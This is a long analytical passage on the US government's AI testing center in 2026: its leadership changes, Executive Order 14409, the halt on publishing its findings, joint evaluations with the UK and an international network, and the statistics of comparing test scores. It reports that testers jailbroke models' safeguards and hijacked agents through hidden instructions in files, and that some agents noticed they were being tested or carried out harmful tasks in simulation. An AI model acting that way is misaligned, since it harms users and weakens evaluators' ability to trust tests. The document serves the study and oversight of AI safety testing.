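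It is harder to tell what developers got from the center's tests. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable (the public version of Mythos) list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US center. This suggests that developers got less from the US center's tests, but it is not conclusive because companies could not publish classified findings.

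The center is also small, with about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to *'It feels like early COVID'*, an August 2026 report by CNN's Hadas Gold. The Associated Press (AP) put its annual allocation at $10 million. Both figures can be right, because the center receives $10 million from Congress and, according to Transformer, a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. The UK institute has roughly six to eight times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

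Developers have asked the government to strengthen the center. OpenAI did so in early June, and Gold found that much of the industry saw the center as the natural place to take its models. This reflects well on the center's technical staff, who have included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. It also suits the companies to deal with one competent office that cannot block a launch, rather than with several agencies that might. But some tests do need a government. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

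### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but Burns held the job for only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and presented the change as the department's own decision. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Transformer's account would explain why the department reversed its own choice within a week.

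The episode probably made recruitment harder. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned at a frontier developer, and candidates from a developer that was out of favor now had reason to expect trouble.

Chris Fall replaced Burns after directing the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spending nearly four years at the nonprofit Mitre. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a successor in the coming weeks.

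Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as the center's acting head. He still held both jobs on November 8, when the AP reported that the center had no permanent leader.

White House officials helped run the center for much of this time. Around April, Lutnick invited two of them to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information reported the invitation, and CNA carried a Reuters summary of that report in October.

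They could do this easily because no statute sets out the center's duties. The AP calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but only custom made it independent. The center has no legal protection from its own government and cannot compel developers to cooperate.

### Who tests what under Executive Order 14409

After the Mythos announcement, officials disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should handle the testing of advanced models, and about how strict it should be. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a process for AI "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played this down, and Hassett later denied that anyone wanted a big new bureaucracy to approve models.

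The center was caught in this dispute. A few days after it announced the May agreements, the announcement disappeared from its website. A source told Axios that staff had been ordered to remove it and given no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Gold later reported that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that President Trump planned to sign.

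Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name the center. Section 3 assigns the main work to three other bodies: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations.

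A model counts as a "covered frontier model" if its cyber abilities reach a threshold set by the director of the NSA. Its developer can then offer the government early access to it.

| Task in Section 3 | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified cyber tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through the director of NIST |
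| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA, and others from the Department of War as appropriate |
| Share assessments with developers and researchers | Treasury, NSA and CISA, "as appropriate" | The same officials as for the tests |
| Determine whether a particular model meets the threshold | "The Federal Government", when a developer asks | Not specified |
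| Choose trusted partners for early access | The government together with the developer | Not specified |

Commerce therefore has a consultative role in designing the tests but no guaranteed role in setting the threshold. NIST can represent the center on test design, but the order does not require anyone to follow NIST's advice.

Readers of the order have disagreed about who controls the results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) that the order empowers the NSA's director to decide when to share assessments. But the order's clause on sharing applies to all three bodies, and the sentence about the director concerns the threshold.

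The NSA may well make the decisions anyway, because its partners are weak. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. In November, TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reported that CISA still had no Senate-confirmed director and that the White House appeared to be sidelining it in a major AI security initiative.

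The order mentions only AI developers and researchers as recipients of the assessments. It does not provide for publishing the results or passing them to allied governments, though it does not forbid either.

The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. The center's mandate still includes biological and chemical risks, as well as unclassified evaluations of cyber risks. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

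### Voluntary review and export controls

Commentators have also disagreed about how voluntary the new review is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it voluntary in form but stressed the weight of the institutions the order creates. The Brennan Center expected that companies could release a model over the government's objections but might suffer for it.

Under the order's "voluntary framework", developers "would be able to" show the government their models for review. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order has no penalty for a developer that does not take part or releases a model before the testers have finished.

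The government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure. Some news reports also got this wrong, describing the period as the 30 days before public release. If partners receive a model weeks before the public does, the government's testers see it even earlier. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump held back from signing it after raising concerns that it would slow innovation.

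The pressure on developers comes from agencies' existing legal powers, which Section 5 leaves intact. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau used one of these powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, apparently after another company had warned of a way around the models' restrictions. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until the dispute was resolved. Gold reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to partners the government had approved.

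A developer can therefore refuse the review without breaking any rule, but it cannot be sure that the government won't restrict its product. If officials use export controls against companies that refuse, participation will no longer be voluntary in practice. One order against one company is not enough to show that such a policy exists, especially since the order came before the new tests were ready.

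The center had little influence on the Mythos decision. According to Transformer, officials briefed Fall on the model's abilities, and the center's staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. The outcome depended much more on people with access to the president, including Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary; Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; and David Sacks, the former AI adviser. The Commerce Department apparently used its legal authority to restrict the model without relying much on its own team that could judge how dangerous the model was.

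The security officials also disagreed with each other. By mid-June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

The three agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. The White House confirmed this on August 3 and invited companies to a briefing the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, and that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

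*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House's voluntary tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date. The White House had still not released the framework by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

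Secrecy makes sense for the tests, as it does for the UK institute's methods, and an attacker could also learn from the tasks. These reasons do not justify hiding the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts, or what happens when testers and developers disagree. A smaller company that missed the briefing would have to join without being able to read the terms. Gold reported that even large developers were confused in late August about which kinds of model the review would cover.

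### What the center stopped publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo described this as a pause while agencies implemented the order, and said the center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gold later described a broader instruction to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings. By November, the AP was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research, in a story La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

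The center continued to publish assessments of Chinese models, so that last description is too broad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. In July the center and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

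The instruction is not public. It most likely covered reports on American developers' models, especially unreleased ones, and still allowed reports on Chinese models that anyone could already download. Officials may also have approved exceptions one at a time. In either case, outsiders could learn what the center thought of a Chinese model but not of the American models it had tested.

Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. In an August 13 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions and publish the results "as appropriate". Keeping such findings secret is hard to justify, since anyone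 with a copy of a model can test how it answers questions about Tiananmen Square.

Readers no longer get the kind of detail that let outsiders check the 2024 o1 report. Selective publication also does particular harm abroad, because a foreign government that sees reports on Chinese models but no matching ones on American models may suspect that trade policy motivates them, even if every test is sound.

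### An accord and a Super Intelligence Force

In September, after several companies' AI agents had broken into real computer systems, Trump asked developers for "tremendous self-policing". At the end of the month, industry leaders met him and signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. MeriTalk describes the accord as a series of voluntary commitments, and Trump called it "morally binding".

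The Israeli news site ynet lists the signatories as Trump and six industry figures, among them Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company promised to set up four layers of control and audit, including strong internal checks on what its models can do and whether they keep to their intended goals.

The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it in connection with its agreements with four outside assessors. But the administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the AP's story what role is left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators. The center could check the evaluators' work, but it would need a clear instruction and access to their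 findings.

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's approach to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department. They report to Trump and Wiles.

The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the Force is to find ways to improve the government's response under existing authorities, which does not suggest a new legal duty for developers. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed Clayton's appointment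 but said it was unclear whether the role would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

The center's second new name also dates from October. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and had directed the executive branch to use the term in official documents. Elsewhere the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, but in US government documents it now means AI in general. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) already used the term on September 30.

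The 2025 renaming gave the center a new mission, but this one changed almost nothing except the vocabulary. The mandate on the center's current page is nearly identical to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is still officially the industry's primary point of contact, even though developers now submit their most capable models to a review that other agencies designed.

### Three officials and the White House

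On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. By November 8, staff had instructions to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

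The official's explanation is plausible. In June the center had tested a model just before the government took it off the market, and its findings seem to have had little influence. The NSA's director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among others, on the threshold, so officials who work for them may have more say over it than they would have had at Commerce. Those officials may also find it easier to compare a model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. Some supporters of the change told the AP that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

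The White House could also influence what the center reports. Critics quoted by the AP fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. But when an office stops publishing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding its findings for security reasons or because they are embarrassing.

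Britain's experience suggests that an institute can move closer to a political leader and keep publishing. The UK institute became part of the prime minister's office in July 2026 and has since published an account of its own accident and the results of its attack tests on OpenAI's newest models. The American center lost much of its freedom to publish in June, months before the plan to move its officials. Restricting its publications was therefore a separate decision, which the White House could reverse without sending anyone back to Commerce.

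On June 26, Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure critical infrastructure, but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center keep working alongside other agencies and to let it publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued, largely on commercial grounds, that open findings help American researchers and developers and that reports on Chinese models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

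In a sharper letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the page on the testing agreements, and the block on reports. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while the center had no permanent director. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and most of his letter concerns competition with China. Both lawmakers trust the center's competence and want the administration to make better use of it, but they pay little attention to how the center's silence looks to allied governments.

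The NSA would not necessarily be a better place for all the testing. Some officials told Gold that the center was the only agency with the right staff for the work and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate it. To repair a safeguard, a developer needs to know exactly how testers broke it, and classification could keep those details from the developer's engineers.

In October, Mingyan Liu proposed a way to make the tests more credible while keeping them secret, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The order explicitly gives the director only the job of setting the standard, but the objection holds if the NSA also decides which models meet it.

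Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which are nonprofits that work for the government under long-term contracts. Those at Mitre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. The centers would assess the models, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", since early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order does not specify who qualifies.

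These research centers do not depend on AI companies for money, so they could give developers and Congress a useful second opinion. A foreign government would find them less reassuring, because the Pentagon would choose them and already funds much of their work. Published criteria for trusted partners would be easier for outsiders to check and would reveal nothing about the tests.

Congress could also give the center a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write the center's current functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST and have it license the organizations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

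A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the center or give its work to someone else, and job candidates could be more confident that the post would last. It would restore the reports only if it also required the center to publish them. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a political group that campaigns for AI safety, predicted in August that Congress would pass major AI legislation within eight months.

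## Joint tests by the US–UK pair and by the whole network

In 2024, while the US center could still publish freely, it and the UK institute tested unreleased models from leading American developers. That year the US center also ran exercises with the wider network, mostly on open-weight models, to find out whether different institutes could get the same result from the same test.

### The memorandum and the tests of Claude and o1

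The US–UK partnership began with an April 2024 memorandum, in which the two sides agreed to share information, cooperate closely and exchange expert staff, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). They wanted a common approach to testing and intended to run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. By that autumn, they were testing unreleased models.

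The first model the two institutes tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary" tests of biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. In US AISI's tests, the model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best older model (35%). In UK AISI's tests, which used a different set of challenges, it solved 36% of those requiring apprentice-level cybersecurity skills, compared with 29% for the best older model. On US AISI's test of AI development, the new Claude made 57% of the improvement that skilled humans had achieved, up from 48%.

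Both teams could usually bypass the model's safeguards, and the US team needed only publicly available jailbreaks. The UK institute withheld its biology results, as it later did for o1.

In the December tests, o1 did better than the upgraded Claude on the American hacking test but worse on the easier British tasks, so someone who saw only the American results would have thought o1 the better hacker. Its lead on the American test came from three cryptography challenges. On the British tasks, which were meant for people with technical training but little knowledge of security, o1 solved 79% and Claude 90%. US AISI and UK AISI put most such differences within the margin of error.

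The two reports also give different scores for Claude on the British apprentice-level tasks, 36% in November and 46% in December, although both describe the same mix of 15 public and 32 private challenges. Anthropic may have changed the model slightly before release, or the testers may have changed their scoring. The December set had only 13 tasks at that level, so the ten-point difference amounts to little more than one task.

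In 2025, much of the institutes' publicized work with OpenAI and Anthropic consisted of attacking safeguards, which the companies then repaired. A reported jailbreak is easier to trust than a score because the developer can check it by trying it. A foreign government told that a model solved 45% of a secret set of tasks has no similar way to check the result. The US and UK institutes did not confirm each other's numbers either, because each mostly ran its own tasks.

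### Three teams and a school mathematics test

The network's first exercise did make that kind of comparison, on much easier material. In October and November 2024, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B and met every week to compare notes. They used three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to see whether the model makes up answers
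- MMMLU, which covers 14 languages

Good models already scored close to the maximum on the first two. That did not matter to the teams, who wanted to learn about the process rather than Llama.

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US scored it at 96.4%, the UK at 94.8% and Singapore at 89.9%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and how much reasoning it allowed. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

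The reading test produced a wider gap, but there was no error to fix. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. These are F1 scores, which combine how much of an answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones. The American score therefore better reflects what a careful user could get from the model, while the British score better reflects what the model does with little help.

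Only the American team ran the language test. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have made the model look weaker in other languages than it was.

### Two institutes, 45% and 55%

Suppose two institutes each run 100 tasks on a new model and find success rates of 45% and 55%. A government that planned to act at 50% or above would get opposite advice from them.

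Chance could explain the gap. The standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of tasks. For a rate of either 45% or 55% on 100 tasks, this is √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap of ten points or more would still occur by chance about one time in six. With 400 tasks in each test, the standard error of the difference would fall to 3.5 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for a ten-point gap.

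This calculation assumes that each institute drew its own tasks. If both used the same 100 tasks, they could learn more by comparing results task by task. Suppose the second institute's runs solved every task that the first's did, plus ten more. Luck would produce such a one-sided pattern about once in 500 comparisons. But if the second institute's runs solved 30 tasks that the first's did not, and the first's solved 20 that the second's did not, the gap would still be ten points and luck could easily explain it. Institutes therefore need to exchange results for each task, not just totals.

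Differences in scoring can produce the same gap without any chance variation. In the same runs of the American hacking test, o1 succeeded in 34.5% of all its attempts but solved 45% of the challenges if one success in ten attempts was enough. Two institutes could therefore report 45% and 55% for identical model behavior. In the pilot, a faulty method of reading answers lowered Llama's score by six points, and different instructions made a nine-point difference.

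Running more tasks does not help with this problem and can hide it. The British and American standard errors on the reading test were only 0.4 and 0.3 points, so the gap between the two scores was nearly 19 times its standard error. A statistician who knew nothing about the prompts would have confidently concluded that the teams had tested different models. US AISI and UK AISI similarly warned that their error bars for o1 did not account for how a different agent design might change the results.

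The difficulty grows as tests become more realistic. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variance. The network's next two exercises moved in that direction.

### Ten languages in Paris

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, had two strands. In one, Singapore and Japan led a test of the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Members prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and nonviolent crime, and attempts to jailbreak the model. Singapore ran both models in every language. A third AI model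 judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its judgments.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

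The AI judge was a bigger problem than the translations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). A ten-point difference between two languages could come from the judge alone. Most languages had only a few human reviewers, and the published results rest on a single run in each language. Some translated prompts still contained English names or references to Japanese media figures, which made them poor imitations of what a local user would write.

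The UK led the other strand, which tested Mistral Large on hacking. It used Cybench, the same 40 challenges that the Americans had given o1, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated the tests to see whether the model's abilities varied by language. The members agreed on prompts in advance and all read the results in Inspect, the UK institute's software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster than in the pilot. It gives lessons about method but no success rates.

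### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which can do harm through their tools as well as their text. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It covered English and eight other languages, adding Hindi to the previous list and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Each agent had 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

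*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not name the two models. The larger, closed-weight model passed 46% of tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. Agents therefore looked much less safe than chatbots, whose pass rates in the Paris exercise had reached about 99% in the best categories.

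That comparison is less reliable than it appears, because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it refused or because it could not use the tools, so an agent with good judgment but poor tool use would have scored badly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in some failure of execution.

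Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone would typically put about 12 points between the highest and lowest of nine such scores. The larger model's scores spanned 24 points. Real differences in safety may explain some of the extra spread, but translation errors also broke some of the tools, and reviewers judged unclear cases differently. The two AI judges disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, usually by being more lenient. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and some carried out the harmful task while advising against it in real life.

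The UK led the hacking strand, the network's most careful study of method. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-source models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They agreed on baseline settings of ten attempts per task and a fixed limit on text, then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Neither extra instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, worsened the results of only one of the two models. Both models' gains levelled off before a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and after five attempts per task, further attempts barely reduced the uncertainty. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Institutes can use these results to see which differences they can ignore.

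The scoring rule still mattered, because the score on about half the Intercode tasks depended on whether one success counted as solving the task. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 39.

### When the United States took part

The American role shrank quickly. The US center helped lead the pilot and commented on the hacking analysis in Paris, but Seah and colleagues do not name it among the nine participants for July 2025. Adan and colleagues, who coded every member's role from the published reports, also found that it took no part in the third exercise.

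| Exercise | Led by | Ran the models | Other work | US role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | US, UK, Singapore | Unspecified input from other members | Joint leader |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Translation or review by other members | Not named |
| Hacking, February 2025 | UK | UK | A French benchmark, Japanese and Korean translations, shared analysis | Input on the analysis |
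| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | New tasks from Kenya, translation and review by several members | Not named |
| Hacking, July 2025 | UK | UK, Australia, EU AI Office | Analysis by Canada, Kenya and South Korea | None, though the testers used its code |

The United States does not appear to have worked on the third exercise, although Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at the network's July 2025 meeting, where members released the results. Japan AISI's announcement of the reports on the second and third exercises refers to ten countries, the size of the whole network, but the third report lists nine participants. Published reports can leave out small contributions, so the Americans may have helped informally.

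In July, the British, Australian and European teams ran the US center's version of Cybench, which the center had posted online.

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network as of October 2026. Its two leading members, the US and UK institutes, have still tested models together, most recently the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### What the leading members can safely share

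The pilot worked because the three teams shared their code and transcripts with each other. Sharing them is much harder when the test concerns biological weapons. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the two leading members should give the rest of the network.

Thurnherr argues that institutes should share useful information with the network by default if it contains no proprietary company information or sensitive research, and if a leak could neither help someone build more capable models nor threaten national security. This covers evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. If information clearly fails either condition, institutes should keep it from the network for now, though they might still share it with one trusted ally. This covers access to unreleased models,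 test results before release, and reports of break-ins at developers.

The hardest decisions fall between the two. Thurnherr would take a case-by-case approach to early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, and results that an institute shares after a model's release.

If the UK and the US shared their testing work with other institutes, those institutes could take on some of it, developers would face fewer conflicting demands, and foreign governments would have more reason to believe the pair's reports. The main risk is that a developer would stop cooperating if its secrets went to nine other institutes. An attacker could also use a leaked method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities.

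Thurnherr also briefly mentions the danger of a research "monoculture", which deserves more weight. If every institute runs the same tasks on the same software, they will all repeat the same mistake, and ten matching results will be little better evidence than one. The pilot's errors came to light partly because the teams had used two different testing platforms.

Under Thurnherr's scheme, institutes would share detailed methods and transcripts only after weighing each case, but they need both to explain a gap between two scores. They can share these details freely for tests of school mathematics but not for tests involving weapons, so results are easiest to check where they matter least.

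In early 2026 the network's members agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but still listed what to share as an open question, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for sensitive weapons and cyber data and for jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The exceptions are sensible, but they cover much of what the US–UK pair tests.

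### How much the network depends on the pair

Doubts about the network's leading members date from its start. A week after its first meeting, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether Britain's apparent reluctance to compel developers and worries about the American institute's future would hold back the new cooperation.

The argument for dependence is that outsiders want to know whether a new model is dangerous, and testers need pre-deployment access to find out in time. Few members have that access, and confidentiality stops those that do from telling the others what they learn. If all of this is true, the network's standing depends on work that most of its members can neither do nor check.

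Early access matters most when a developer can still repair a fault, but some important findings do not need it. Public jailbreaks worked on Claude in 2024, and any member could have tried them on the released model. The UK institute's Zero Energy results changed official security advice even after GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale, though a tester without pre-release access might have found less. An institute can repeat a test on an open-weight model as often as it likes. But everyone else has the model too, so nobody can recall it if the test finds a problem, and the institute learns little about stronger models that companies keep on their own servers.

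Few members have early access to models. All the models that the network has named in its exercises were open-weight, and the US–UK pair did its pre-release tests without the other eight members. But even the pair has not been able to depend on access for its standing. Anthropic has refused the UK institute one model, and the US center no longer publishes its tests of American models, so those tests don't improve the network's reputation, however good the center's access is.

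The claim about confidentiality is too strong. The pair published its main findings on Claude four weeks after release and those on o1 after 13 days. For a member that wants to advise its own government, a delay of that length is only a nuisance. The UK's biology results and private tasks remain secret. Any institute with access to the released o1 could have repeated the American hacking test once it had the public challenges and the code, but no outsider can repeat the tests on the UK's 32 private challenges. The UK has a good reason to keep these private, since a model may have seen public tasks during training.

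Shared tools are the best evidence that the network does not depend on any one member. The July 2025 exercise used software from the United States, the UK and Singapore, although no Americans took part. When a member withdraws, the network loses its staff and access, but the others can keep using the tools it has published as long as somebody maintains them. Singapore led part of every exercise and ran models in all of them, although it is not one of the network's leading members. For joint testing, the network has relied more on the UK and Singapore than on the United States.

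One exercise without the Americans is weak evidence of resilience, though, and the network published no other in the following 15 months, for reasons that are not public. Members kept meeting and wrote guidance, but the network stopped producing the kind of result that had shown it could work as a group.

The exercises also gave other testers good reason to respect the network's work. Each report puts method ahead of findings about the models, and the July 2025 report withholds the models' names. A minister who wants to know whether the newest American model can break into a power grid would learn nothing from these reports, and would have to ask the British or American government or the developer.

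The leading members could reduce that dependence without breaking their promises to developers. After a model's release, they could give another institute their task-by-task results on the public challenges. That institute could repeat the test on the released version and publish any disagreement. A foreign government would then have a second measurement from an institute that did not risk losing early access.

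## Government tests of Chinese models

Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which the US center can test without the agreements it needs for unreleased American ones. But readers abroad have reason to doubt its results, because they know it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

The center published its first report of this kind in September 2025. It ran 19 benchmarks on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

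The security results looked even worse. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their data, which testers call agent hijacking. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek for the same results.

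Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The center's staff had been more careful and acknowledged methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk.

In December CAISI published its assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It rated Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That rating slightly understates Kimi's results. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, the hacking challenges that the Americans had given o1, but on another hacking benchmark Kimi solved 50.5% of tasks and DeepSeek 36.7%. Kimi also scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly more than GPT-5.

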